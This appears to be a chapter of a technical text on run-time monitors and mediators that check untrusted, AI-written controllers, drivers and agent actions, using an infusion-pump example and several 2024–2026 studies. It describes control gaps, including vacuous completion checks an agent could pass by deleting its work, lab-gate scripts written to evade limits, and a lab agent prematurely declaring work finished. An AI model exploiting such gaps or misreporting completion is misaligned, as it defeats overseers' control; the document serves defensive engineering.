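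## Monitors that check contracts while the program runs

Detecting a wrong or missing motor command requires another component to observe the controller while it runs and compare its behaviour with the contract. A monitor does this and reports any violation. Unlike a mediator, it need not approve each effect in advance.

### Assertions on inputs and outputs

The simplest run-time check is an assertion, a condition that a program evaluates when it reaches a particular point. An assertion at the start of a procedure checks the inputs, and one at the end checks the output. A failed input check means that the caller broke the contract, while a failed output check means that the procedure broke it.

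Engineers can turn the proof contract for the pump's Set_Rate procedure into two assertions, checking the precondition on entry and the postcondition on exit. With defect A, the overdose after an occlusion alarm, the exit assertion fails because the commanded rate differs from the ordered one. The check takes a few comparisons and requires no reasoning about other orders. It also uses the value the processor actually computed, so it can catch some errors caused by the compiler or a flipped bit. However, it can't detect defect A until somebody clears an occlusion alarm, in a test or on a ward.

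A range contract, which requires only that the commanded rate lie between 0 and 20 mL/h, also catches defect A. Neither check catches defect B, the mixed-up orders. To catch it, a monitor has to get the order from a source other than the controller, such as the component that receives orders from the hospital.

Assertions inside the controller are also easy to lose. One compiler setting removes all of C's standard assertions, and a generator that rewrites the procedure may leave them out. If the generator may be adversarial, the monitor should run in a separate partition and read the motor commands directly.

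### From a written rule to an automaton

An assertion checks a condition at one moment, but many rules are about the order of events. For example, the pump's motor must stay off until the pump passes its self-test. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, this rule is "off U passed", where U means "until". The formula also requires the self-test to pass eventually.

A tool can compile such a formula into an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them:

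| State | Verdict | If the self-test passes | If the motor starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Not yet known | Move to Satisfied | Move to Violated |
| Satisfied | True | Stay | Stay |
| Violated | False | Stay | Stay |

The monitor stores only its current state, so it needs no more memory for a week's infusion than for an hour's. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) defines the verdict as "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the rule, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise, so a verdict of "true" or "false" is final.

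Some rules apply to many objects at once. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule against checking whether a user may open a file and then opening it, because an attacker could swap the file in between. Suppose a program checks file 2, opens file 1, checks file 2 again and then checks file 1. A monitor that ignored the file names would raise a false alarm, because the first check is followed by an opening. The paper's tool, PyMOP, splits the trace by file and runs a separate copy of the automaton for each, and neither copy finds a violation. A monitor for a pump that can have two orders open at once would need one copy per order.

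### A thermostat monitor, step by step

Copilot is a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental aircraft and rovers. Its compiler turns each monitor into C code. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, illustrate it with a thermostat. A sensor supplies a number from 0 to 255, and the monitor converts it to a temperature between −50 and 100 °C:

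temperature = reading × 150/255 − 50

The monitor keeps the last five temperatures, which all start at 19.5. At each step it averages them and calls "heaton" if the average is below 18, or "heatoff" if it is above 21. It then replaces the oldest temperature with the new one. Scott and colleagues use 150 and 95 as the first two readings. If the third is also 95, the run looks like this:

| Step | Average | Trigger | New reading | New temperature |
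|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | None | 150 | 38.2 |
| 2 | 23.2 | heatoff | 95 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 20.5 | None | 95 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 17.8 | heaton | | |

At step 2, for instance, the average is (4 × 19.5 + 38.2)/5 = 23.2. A reading affects the triggers one step after it arrives.

The averaging smooths out noise but absorbs only moderate errors. If the other four readings are 19.5 °C, a single reading above 27 °C raises the average above 21 °C and turns the heating off, since (4 × 19.5 + 27) / 5 = 21. The monitor can't distinguish a hot room from a faulty sensor, and whoever chose five samples had to decide how much error to tolerate.

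Copilot accepts only monitors that depend on a limited number of past values. The C code it produces therefore uses a fixed amount of memory and contains no loops or recursion, which makes it suitable for small embedded processors.

### What a finite trace can settle

A monitor has only seen the run so far, while a rule may concern everything that happens afterwards. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard account of this problem in 1985. They distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. More exactly:

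- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put things right.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

They also proved that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. "Safety" in this sense is unrelated to injury, so the requirement that an alarm eventually sounds is a liveness property, even if a patient depends on the alarm.

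Bollig uses a further term, co-safety, for properties that a finite beginning can establish for good. In the pump, the possibilities look like this (G means "always" and F means "eventually"):

| Rule | Formula | Verdicts a monitor can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The rate never exceeds 20 mL/h | G (rate ≤ 20) | False |
| The infusion eventually finishes | F finished | True |
| The motor stays off until the self-test passes | off U passed | True or false |
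| The controller keeps sending commands | G F command | Neither |

The last rule is the natural way to exclude defect C, in which the controller stops sending commands, but the monitor would answer "?" forever. It could never report a violation, because another command might still come after any silence, and it could never confirm that the rule holds, because any command might be the last.

A deadline solves this by turning the rule into a safety property. If the rule allows no more than five seconds between commands during an infusion, the monitor can report a violation as soon as five seconds pass without one. The deadline should leave some room for harmless delays, which adds little risk here because the pump delivers only about 7 microlitres in five seconds at the ordered rate.

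Copilot monitors can run at regular intervals or whenever new data arrives. A monitor for this rule has to run at regular intervals, because a silent controller supplies no new data.

Bollig calls a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation of the run would lead to a definite verdict. This does not guarantee a verdict, because the actual run may not take that continuation. For example, the second rule in the table is monitorable, but it stays at "?" if the infusion never finishes.

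What a monitor can observe matters as much as the rule it checks. Bollig describes systems in which a fault is undetectable because faulty and correct runs look identical to the observer. For example, a monitor that observes only motor commands cannot distinguish a patient who wrongly receives 8 mL/h from one whose doctor ordered that rate. No rule can detect the error unless the monitor also has access to the order.

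### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can prevent violations only by stopping the program before a forbidden step. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor decides based only on the steps so far, so if it stops one run, it stops every run that begins the same way. It can therefore rightly stop a run only if no continuation would have been acceptable, which is the definition of a safety violation.

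A monitor cannot enforce every safety property this way, though. The five-second deadline is a safety property, but stopping a controller that no longer sends commands does not produce the missing command. The monitor can only raise an alarm or hand control to something else.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. Suppose the hospital sends each new order as two messages, one with the drug and one with the rate, and the pump must act on both or neither. After the first message, the order can still be completed, so no safety violation has occurred. An edit automaton can hold back the first message until the second arrives and then release both. If the second never arrives, the pump keeps its old order.

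This works for messages because they can be delayed, but a motor command that should take effect now can't be held back until there is evidence about the next minute. A monitor that inserts missing motor commands also has to determine the right rate, which makes it a second controller that somebody has to verify.

### Rules that compare several runs

Secrecy is harder to monitor because detecting a leak may require comparing more than one run. Suppose the pump is allowed to send its manufacturer a status message every minute, and malicious code sends the message a fraction of a second late whenever the drug is morphine. Someone who knows what the delay means can work out who is receiving morphine. The trace of any single run shows an ordinary message with an ordinary delay, so the leak can be detected only by comparing infusions with morphine to infusions without it.

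Bollig's definition of this kind of secrecy, called opacity, requires that for every run in which the secret event happens, there is another run that looks the same from outside but doesn't contain the event. An observer therefore can't conclude that the event happened. Opacity is a hyperproperty, which means a property that relates several runs. Researchers have built monitors that compare traces from different runs, but a monitor inside one pump has only that pump's trace.

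A practical substitute is a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run, such as forbidding the controller to make any network connections. A monitor that sees the network traffic can then catch defect D, the leak of patient records, at the first connection attempt. The rule also forbids harmless connections, but this matters little if the controller doesn't need any.

### How much monitoring slows a program

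The largest studies of how much monitoring slows software measured tests of ordinary Java and Python programs. In *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, Guan and Legunsen (2024) used the tool JavaMOP to check 1,544 open-source Java projects against 160 rules for using Java's standard library. With monitoring, the tests took 23.6 times as long on average, with a median of 7.9 times. Monitoring added less than 12.5 seconds in about 41% of projects, but 28.7 hours in one.

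These figures would overstate the slowdown on a running device. About 60% of the monitoring time went into instrumentation, the insertion of code that reports events to the monitors, which happens only once in a deployed program, when it starts. A device would also have a handful of rules instead of 160. Even at 24 times the normal duration, a task that normally takes a millisecond would take 24 milliseconds. That is well within a pump controller's limit of one second per command, but too slow for a flight-control program that has to finish every ten milliseconds.

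Guan and Legunsen also found that 99.87% of the monitors were redundant for finding bugs, because they checked sequences of events that other monitors had already checked. *Faster Runtime Verification during Testing via Feedback Guided Selective Monitoring* (2025) describes Valg, a tool that learns during testing which monitors to skip. It ran up to 20 times as fast as JavaMOP and still found 99.6% of the violations, although with its default settings it checked only 77% of the distinct sequences.

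A monitor on a ward has to repeat its checks, because if defect A occurs a second time, a second patient is about to receive the overdose. Skipping repeated checks makes sense for a developer, who needs to see each bug only once.

### False alarms from published specifications

A monitor's usefulness depends on the quality of its rules. In *How Good are the Specs?*, Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016) checked 200 Java projects against 182 rules that researchers had written by hand from the documentation of Java's library, and 17 that a program had inferred from recorded runs. They examined 652 violations of the handwritten rules, of which about 83% were false alarms, and 200 violations of the inferred rules, of which about 98% were false alarms.

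The monitors did find real bugs. The team reported 95, and developers had accepted or fixed 74 by the time of publication. But in an extended version of the study, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues add that only 11 of the 182 handwritten rules led to any bug. Examining the violations and proposing fixes took about 1,200 hours, or nearly an hour and a half per violation. When the team later repeated the experiment on 18 larger and better-maintained projects, without the 21 rules it had found to be broken or useless, the false alarm rate was 86%.

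Shen and colleagues had better results in Python, with 73 new rules. Of the 240 distinct violations they examined, 50% were real bugs, 43% were false alarms, and the rest were too hard to judge. They chose which violations to examine, so these rates are not strictly comparable with those for Java. Many of the real bugs were minor. More than a third of their reports to developers came from one rule, about an inefficient way to search a list.

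They trace the false alarms to three causes, similar to those in Java. Some rules forbid legitimate uses, such as leaving a random number generator unseeded when nobody needs to reproduce the result. Others are too strict because the people who wrote them lacked specialist knowledge. In the remaining cases, the monitor missed relevant events, such as a file access inside another library.

The percentages are a poor guide to how well a contract that engineers write for one pump would work, since these rules had to fit thousands of unrelated programs. The causes of the false alarms are more likely to apply to the pump. A rule that requires a command every five seconds would raise a false alarm whenever a nurse paused the infusion, unless its author had allowed for pauses. Even a rule that allowed for them would raise a false alarm if the monitor never received the message that the nurse had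 pressed "pause".

### Checkers inferred from tests

Most software has tests but no formal contract. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn existing tests into run-time checkers. This is difficult mainly because a test describes a single case. The pump test for defect A, for example, checks for a rate of 5 mL/h after the alarm, but a checker that always required 5 mL/h would be wrong for any order with a different rate. The model has to infer that 5 mL/h stands for the ordered rate.

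FlyCatcher first prompts the model to identify the operations in the test that change the system's state. The model then writes a checker that keeps its own record of that state, updates the record after each of these operations, and compares it with the real system. For the pump, the record might contain the current order. At this stage FlyCatcher does not show the model the code of the tested operations, so that the model can't copy the code's behaviour into the checker. FlyCatcher then compiles the checker and runs it alongside other tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

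FlyCatcher used Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, to produce 334 checkers from 400 tests of four large Java systems. Of these, 300 also raised no violation when Souza and colleagues ran each system's whole test suite. Most checkers needed retries, since only 48 passed FlyCatcher's own validation at the first attempt. A checker cost about $0.60 in model fees. The tests took between 2.7% and 40.3% longer with the checkers switched on, depending on the system.

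Souza and colleagues count a checker as correct if it raises no violation in the existing tests. But a pump test might clear an occlusion alarm without checking the rate. If the controller contains defect A, a good checker would report a violation during that test, and FlyCatcher would treat the report as the checker's mistake and ask the model to correct it. The method is therefore better suited to detecting later departures from present behaviour than to finding faults that the existing tests trigger but don't detect.

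To measure how many faults the checkers catch, Souza and colleagues planted small faults in ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers. The original tests ran 1,822 of these faults without detecting them, and the checkers caught 26 of those, or 1.4%. The team examined 30 of the faults that the checkers missed and found that 18 were not real faults, because they did not change the program's behaviour. If that sample is representative, the checkers caught about 3.5% of the real faults that the tests had missed.

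An older tool, T2C, caught 5 of the 26 faults that FlyCatcher caught. Souza and colleagues conclude that FlyCatcher detects 5.2 times as many faults as T2C, but they ran T2C only on those 26, so the comparison leaves out any faults that T2C would have caught and FlyCatcher missed.

During runs with simulated network failures, the ZooKeeper checkers reported 169 violations in 5.5 million calls, all of which the team counted as false. Even at that low rate, a pump monitor that ran once a second, making 86,400 checks a day, would raise between two and three false alarms daily on every pump. In Cassandra, a database, the checkers raised none in 37,600 calls. At the ZooKeeper rate, only about one would be expected in that many calls, so this is weak evidence that the Cassandra checkers had a lower false alarm rate.

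Another problem is that FlyCatcher's checkers identify each operation by its full name in the source code, so they have nothing to attach to if a generator rewrites the program with different names. A contract on the commands that reach the motor would still apply.

Language models can also draft temporal rules from requirements in plain English. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, supports this use but insists that someone validate the drafts and that a formal tool build the monitor from them. Otherwise, a subtle error in a rule could undermine the monitor's protection.

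### Who checks the monitor

A monitor that has failed silently looks like one with nothing to report. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, studied automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. They found 47 that had passed review but were vacuous, meaning that they succeed when the thing they should examine is missing. An agent could pass one of these checks by deleting its work. The pump's range contract has the same weakness, because a controller that sends no commands never breaks it.

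They also describe checks in which the party being checked supplies the value it must match. A pump monitor that got the current order from the controller would have this flaw and miss defect B.

After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks wrongly accepted none of 209 planted faults. But the same checks accepted 23.3% of planted faults of a new kind. Engineers who use planted faults to improve a monitor should therefore set others aside for testing it.

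Checking the same rules with a second monitor can expose errors in how the first evaluates them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents on simulated missions such as medical evacuations. Its developers exported the recorded runs and the temporal rules to MonPoly, an independent monitoring engine, and compared the two sets of verdicts. This comparison would not reveal a mistake in a rule itself, because both engines apply the same rule.

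### Proving that the compiled monitor is right

Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which tries to prove, each time Copilot compiles a monitor, that the C code behaves exactly like the original description. For every possible series of inputs, both must call the same triggers at the same steps with the same values. The tool also proves either that the C code can't crash or that it fails only where the original would.

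The proof works by induction. CopilotVerifier first shows that the two versions start in matching states. It then assumes that they match at an arbitrary step and shows that they call the same triggers and still match one step later. The two versions therefore match at every step.

For the thermostat, the first part has five small proofs, one for each initial value of 19.5. The second part has 44 proofs. Ten show that the stored temperatures agree before and after the step, 30 show that the code never reads or writes outside its five-place buffer, and four show that the triggers agree. An automatic solver completes them all.

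While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found eight bugs in Copilot, all since fixed. Some produced C code that accessed memory incorrectly, and one of these had gone unnoticed until recently. Another affected a function that returns the sign of a number. For zero, Copilot's definition gave 0 but the C code gave 1. A pump monitor that used this function to tell whether the motor was turning would have treated a stopped motor as a running one.

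The project took just under a year, far less than it usually takes to prove a whole compiler correct, because the tool checks each compiled monitor separately and relies on existing software for most of the reasoning. NASA's Langley Research Center has used the tool on monitors that flew on drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The evidence that those monitors used limited time and memory came from randomised tests and measurements, not from the proof.

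The proof also depends on the compiler Clang correctly translating the C code into the form the tool analyses, and on the tool's models of that form and of Copilot being accurate. The tool analyses a version compiled with little optimisation, but the version on the aircraft may be optimised further. The proof doesn't cover any errors the compiler introduces during that further optimisation.

By default, CopilotVerifier also doesn't reason about the results of arithmetic on decimal numbers. It checks only that both versions apply the same operations in the same order. This can make it reject a correct program, but not accept a wrong one. For example, if the thermostat's author has the monitor divide 150 by 255 instead of supplying the result, the proof may fail because the C compiler does the division in advance.

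The proof also does not show that 18 and 21 degrees are sensible limits or that five samples are enough. It assumes that the trigger functions, which the surrounding application must supply, behave properly and do not interfere with the monitor's memory. For the thermostat, the proof covers the call to "heatoff" but not the code that then switches off the heating.

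## Mediators that check each effect before it happens

A monitor that only reports violations would report defect A, the overdose after an occlusion alarm, when the motor was already running at 50 mL/h. To prevent the overdose, the check has to come between the controller and the motor. A mediator is a trusted component, and the only one that can perform effects. The controller requests each motor command, and the mediator checks the request before sending the command.

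Hu and colleagues propose this arrangement for device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to run disks, network cards and other hardware. Drivers account for a large share of the code and faults in an operating system's kernel. Engineers also have to tune them for thousands of different devices, which is a good reason to let an AI system regenerate them. But a bad driver can do permanent damage. If it overwrites the wrong part of a disk, replacing the driver will not restore the data.

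### How a driver proposes and a mediator commits

Suppose a program saves a file, and the kernel turns this into a request to write eight blocks of data from memory buffer B to the disk, starting at block 100. A conventional driver would translate the request into a disk command and send it. In Hu and colleagues' design, the AI-written driver has no access to the disk or to the kernel's memory. People write the mediator by hand, and it stays the same when the driver changes. It handles the request in five steps:

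1. **Dispatch.** The mediator keeps the kernel's request and passes the task to the driver.
2. **Observe.** The driver asks which slots in the disk's command queue are free and which memory buffers it may use. The mediator answers and attaches a token that the driver can't forge. The token identifies the request and the version of the information the driver received, and it has an expiry time.
3. **Propose.** The driver submits a complete disk command together with the token.
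4. **Validate.** The mediator rejects the proposal if the token is expired or already used, or if the information has changed in the meantime. It then compares the command with the request it kept. The operation, block number, length and buffer must all match. The driver may choose only the queue slot, which must be free.
5. **Commit.** The mediator sends the command, reads the disk's response and reports the result to the kernel.

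The mediator verifies everything the driver reports, including the result of each write. The specification lists three possible results of a write (success, an error that leaves the disk unchanged, and a partial write) and defines how the mediator should update its records after each.

The mediator also sends the commands it approves. If the driver sent them, it could change a command after the approval.

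Each token works for only one proposal, whether or not the mediator accepts it, so one request leads to at most one write unless the system crashes. The pump would need a similar rule, because ten commands of 1.4 microlitres each in one second would deliver the drug at 50 mL/h, as defect A does, even though each command is correct by itself.

### Block 200 instead of block 100

Now suppose the driver proposes to write to block 200 instead of block 100, and everything else in the command is right. The disk would overwrite data that nobody asked it to touch. Hu and colleagues explain why three other checks would miss this:

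- **Memory protection.** An IOMMU checks which memory a device may use. The command names the correct buffer, B, and the IOMMU never receives the block number.
- **A device-safety monitor.** Such a monitor checks whether a command is safe for the disk. Block 200 is a legal place to write, and the monitor has no copy of the kernel's request to compare it with.
- **Tests before installation.** Tests cover only a sample of requests, and the driver may go wrong only for blocks outside the sample.

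The mediator has the request, so it only has to check whether 100 and 200 match. They don't, so it rejects the proposal and nothing reaches the disk.

Device-safety monitors already exist. *Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism* (Williams, Reynolds and colleagues, 2008) describes one that checks every operation of a driver against a small set of rules for its device. If the driver attempts an illegal operation, the system terminates the driver and resets the device. The team estimated that writing the rules for a new device takes one to five days.

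In an experiment imitating malicious drivers, about one in every 16,384 operations of a network card's driver was changed at random. When the monitor accepted everything, the 31st run left the card permanently unusable. With the monitor's real rules enforced, 1,200 runs did no damage.

Williams and colleagues deliberately did not check whether a driver carries out applications' requests, and thought such checks belonged in higher layers of software. Hu and colleagues propose adding this check at the driver.

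### Six conditions on effects

A mediator must be able to check an effect without redoing the work of the code it checks. Hu and colleagues give six conditions for this, all of which disk commands can meet. Their counterexample is a mediator that checks the individual block writes of a file system, the software that organises a disk's blocks into files and folders.

Three of the conditions depend mainly on the kind of effect the mediator receives:

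- **Legibility.** Each effect must show which operation it belongs to. A disk command states whether it is a read or a write. A write to a block that holds part of a folder could belong to creating the folder, renaming it, deleting it or corrupting it.
- **Spec-input observability.** The mediator must be able to observe everything on which the specification's answer depends. Whether a user may create a folder depends on that user's permissions, but block writes carry no information about the user.
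- **Correlatability.** The mediator must be able to group effects by operation and put them in order. Each disk command is complete in itself, whereas block writes from several simultaneous operations arrive mixed together and unlabelled.

The other three depend on how engineers build the system:

- **Completeness.** Every change has to go through the mediator. If the driver shares writable memory with the kernel, for example, it can change things without proposing anything.
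- **Outcome enumerability.** The specification must list every result an effect can have, so that the mediator never has to guess what happened.
- **Explicit durability.** Making data permanent must be an effect of its own. A disk may report a successful write before the data is safe from a power cut, so the driver should also propose a "flush" command, and the mediator should check that the disk confirmed it.

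The mediator should receive requests at the same level of detail as the specification. If the specification is about folders, the mediator should receive requests such as "create this folder". A mediator that receives only block writes has to work out which operations they belong to, so it would end up containing much of the file system it is supposed to check.

Even at the right level, some mediators have to track much more than others. A mediator for a disk driver has to track queue slots and memory buffers, while one for a file system needs its own record of every file name and a fingerprint of every file's contents.

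### What the guarantee covers

Hu and colleagues call their guarantee committed-trace safety, which means that the effects the mediator has performed always form the beginning of some sequence that the specification allows. If the kernel requests writes to blocks 100 and 300, a run that has written only to block 100 satisfies the guarantee because the write to block 300 can still follow, but a run that has written to block 200 violates it.

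A run with no writes also satisfies the guarantee, since the empty sequence is the beginning of every allowed sequence. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the driver will do its job. Where the specification leaves a choice, the driver may also take the worst permitted option every time. The guarantee doesn't cover information leaked through the timing of effects, and if the specification is wrong, the mediator will enforce the mistake.

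It also assumes that the specification, the program that interprets it, and the code that sends commands to the device are all correct. The driver must be unable to bypass the mediator, which requires the kind of isolation that sandboxes provide. The mediator must commit one effect at a time, the list of results must be complete, and engineers must state what a crash can do.

Hu and colleagues claim that the advantage of using a mediator is that a regenerated driver requires no new evidence, because the specification stays the same. They don't claim that a mediator leaves less to trust than a proof does.

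Hu and colleagues' position paper includes no implementation, proof or measurements, so it leaves open how large the mediator would be, how much delay it would add, and how often proposals would be out of date when the mediator checked them. The older monitor gives a rough idea of the overhead. A monitored network card carried about as much data as one with an ordinary trusted driver, but while streaming video, the monitored drivers used about 2.5 times as much processor time as unmonitored drivers in the same system's kernel. For a USB disk, 80% of checks took less than 2 microseconds and the rest took 190 or more. This overhead would hardly matter for a pump that sends one command a second, but it might for a fast disk.

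In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) provide a proof for AI agents of the kind that Hu and colleagues lack. They studied PocketFlow, a small framework that connects language models to tools. They represent the AI model as a procedure that can return any action the framework can express, and use the verifier Dafny to prove that the framework follows its policy whichever action the model returns. The result therefore doesn't depend on the model's training or goals.

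Hu and colleagues list Moon and Varshney's paper among work that assumes an honest generator. That seems wrong, since the proof holds even if the model chooses the worst possible action every time. Moon and Varshney do assume that every effect passes through the framework, and they recommend running the framework in a sandbox in case of lower-level bugs. They also assume that the policy is correct, that the events in their formal model match real effects, and that Dafny and its compiler can be trusted. The same approach might work for a disk driver's mediator, but it would also need an accurate description of the disk commands.

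### An AI agent in a physics laboratory

Wang, Qi and colleagues describe a working gate between AI-written code and delicate equipment at a Duke University laboratory in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026). The laboratory holds charged atoms in an electric trap and manipulates them with lasers, and physicists constantly have to recalibrate such equipment. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the control scripts from scratch and studies the results, but every command it gives goes to the gate first.

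The gate searches each script for forbidden instructions and then runs it in a simulator on a separate computer. The simulator lists every hardware operation the script would perform, such as setting a voltage or a laser pulse's frequency. The gate compares each operation with limits the laboratory's staff have set for that device, and blocks the script if any operation exceeds a limit. If the script uses a device that has no limits, or the simulator's result is unclear, a person has to decide whether to allow the script.

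When everything is within the limits, the gate issues an authorization token for that exact call. The token works once, and a changed script needs a new one. A person must authorize the most sensitive operations, such as switching off the trap's electric field, which would lose all the ions. The gate rejects any script that operates the oxygen valve, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

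The agent built a calibration procedure in five stages, each starting from a short prompt and some facts about the equipment. It cooled the ions with a laser, found the exact frequency of an atomic transition, cooled the ions further, and then measured the calcium ion's response to laser pulses in two ways. It needed advice only in the third stage, where the operator told it to take more measurements and use a stricter test of their quality. The operator then asked for a faster method, and the agent cut the cooling time from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

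A harder task was to cancel the magnetic noise from the building's 60 Hz power supply. The agent measured the noise with the ion and used a separate waveform generator to produce an opposing field. This extended the lifetime of the ion's quantum signal from about 0.18 milliseconds to about 1.5 milliseconds. Timing every measurement to the same point in the power cycle worked equally well, but the agent's method doesn't require this.

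The operator had to intervene repeatedly in this task. The agent kept adjusting the same two settings after this stopped helping, and more than once it declared the work finished too early. When the researchers later asked the same model the separate physics questions in a fresh conversation, it answered them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had the knowledge but did not recognise when to change its approach.

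The gate also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a separate test, but these were routine scripts of the kind it was built for. An unusual experiment would be more likely to need a person's approval. In deliberate attacks, the gate blocked every openly requested operation that exceeded a set limit, but some scripts written to evade it got through. It therefore protects the equipment much better against mistakes than against a determined adversary.

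### What the laboratory's gate doesn't check

The simulator follows only one path through each script. Suppose a script counts the photons an ion emits and uses a longer laser pulse if the count is high. The simulator has no real ion and always returns a count of zero, so the longer pulse never appears in its list of operations. Checking every path soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no measurements give 1,024 paths and thirty give more than a billion. The gate's guarantee covers only scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements, which was true of all the calibrations at Duke. The gate rejects other scripts when it recognises them.

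To save time, the gate stores a fingerprint of each script it approves and doesn't simulate that script again. These approvals don't expire. If the staff lower a power limit on Tuesday, a script that passed on Monday can still run at the old power until somebody cancels its approval by hand. Wang and colleagues decided against re-simulating every stored script whenever a limit changes, because this would take too long during routine tuning. A faster solution might be to store the version of the limits with each approval, much as Hu and colleagues' tokens do, and to repeat a simulation only if the agent resubmits the script after the limits change.

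The gate also does not check whether an experiment is sensible. A script can keep every device within its limits and still measure nothing useful. The researchers expect the agent to notice the poor results and correct itself, which is reasonable in a laboratory where a pointless experiment wastes only time. With defect B, the pump's mixed-up orders, however, a command within the limits gives a patient the wrong dose.

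In terms of Hu and colleagues' two questions, the Duke gate makes an admission check. Before a script starts, the gate checks whether all its operations are permitted, but not whether they are correct. This suits scripts that run briefly and follow a fixed sequence. A pump controller's commands need checking one at a time, as they occur, because one simulated run would reveal little about the controller.

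### A mediator for the pump

Suppose engineers give the pump a mediator that alone can drive the motor. Hu and colleagues' conditions then turn into a list of practical requirements:

| Condition | What it might require in the pump |
|---|---|
| Legibility | Proposals such as "deliver 1.4 microlitres for infusion 12", since a bare motor pulse could also belong to priming the line |
| Spec-input observability | The current order and alarm state, from a source other than the controller |
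| Correlatability | An infusion number on every proposal, and a fixed order of commands |
| Completeness | No other route to the motor, even for the priming button |
| Outcome enumerability | A full list of what the motor can report, such as moved, stalled or moved partway |
| Explicit durability | A record of the delivered volume that survives a power cut |

With defect A, the controller proposes 50 mL/h after the nurse clears the alarm. The mediator has a stored order for 5 mL/h, so it rejects the proposal before the motor moves. It does this regardless of which part of the controller produced the number or whether the same thing ever happened in a test.

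The same comparison stops defect B, because 8 doesn't match 5, but only if the mediator, like the monitor, gets the order from somewhere other than the controller. The mediator must also know which of two open orders belongs to this patient. A nurse could provide that information by scanning the patient's wristband at the pump.

In defect C, the controller stops sending commands, so the mediator has nothing to reject. The mediator therefore needs a deadline, as the monitor does.

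In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) build deadlines into the Airlock, their mediator for AI agents. The Airlock runs its own control step between the agent's requests. As a deadline approaches, this step can end the contract and, for instance, refund the customer, whether or not the agent cooperates.

The Airlock also requires the agent to attach a machine-checkable proof to every request. In one example, an agent arranges a trip with a budget of 2,000 euros. It may choose the amounts and order of payments, but before each payment it must prove that the payment, including fees, can't take the total over the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues formalised the system in the proof assistant Lean and proved that the contract holds even if the agent is malicious, provided that the tool descriptions are accurate and the agent can't bypass the Airlock.

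They also handle delay differently from Hu and colleagues, whose system rejects a proposal if the relevant information has changed since the driver observed it. The Airlock's agent has to prove that its request will still be safe after up to n further control steps. The proof is no longer valid if the Airlock has taken more than n steps by the time it is ready to act. A larger n gives the agent more time but requires it to prove safety in more possible situations.

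The mediator has to do little to prevent defect D, the leak of patient records. A sandbox already keeps the controller off the network, and the mediator offers no operation that sends records.

A mediator that knows the ordered rate could send the right command itself, so it isn't obvious why the pump needs an AI-written controller to propose it. For a constant infusion, the controller would mostly handle the keypad, the display and the alarms. Mediation is more useful when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a controller might plan how to vary the rate overnight while keeping the total dose and every hourly dose within the doctor's limits. Similarly, the disk driver can arrange the queue in any way that makes the disk faster, while the mediator checks only that each command matches a request.

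### Rules that change

Engineers who replace the controller can keep the mediator, but they will still have to revise its rules, and those revisions can go wrong in surprising ways. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe an AI agent that is permitted to delete files A and B once each. The monitor checks the permission for B first, then the one for A, and uses the first that fits. The agent can delete A and then B.

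Suppose somebody then widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up that permission and leaves none for B, so the agent can't finish the legitimate task of deleting both files. It can, however, delete A twice, which was forbidden before the change.

Agenra is a working monitor for AI agents' tool calls, and its developers proved properties of its core in Lean. When permissions are revised, a separate check tries to prove that every sequence of calls allowed under the old permissions will still work under the new ones. Of 51 revisions the researchers wrote, the check certified all 21 that preserved the legitimate tasks and none of the 30 that broke one.

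A certified revision can still be unsafe. In another example, an agent must send Alice a report once. Raising the limit to two sends preserves every legitimate task but also lets the agent send a second copy. The check shows only that the old tasks still work, so someone has to decide separately whether the new permissions allow too much.

Agenra can require approval of one exact call, as the Duke gate does, and a failed attempt still counts towards the limit. If the agent's message to Alice fails, the agent can't simply try again. This rule makes sense for email, because the first message may have arrived despite the error. It would be a bad rule for a pump unless the mediator had another way to continue the infusion.

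Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't enforce a requirement nobody has written down. An early policy for the report to Alice required only that the text be classified as public, so the agent could have sent her some other public text. The team then added a rule that the text must come from the step that removes private information.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

All these mediators decide by fixed rules. Given the same rules, proposal and recorded state, they reach the same verdict, and an engineer can find out why. Wang and colleagues kept language models out of the gate's decisions so that a model's mistakes couldn't affect the verdict. But these rules cover only what somebody has managed to state precisely, so the gate can't recognise a pointless experiment.

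An AI monitor can make that kind of judgement. It reads an agent's actions, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning, and estimates whether something is wrong. Nobody has to anticipate each case, but the estimate may be mistaken. Developers now commonly use one advanced AI model to monitor another, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

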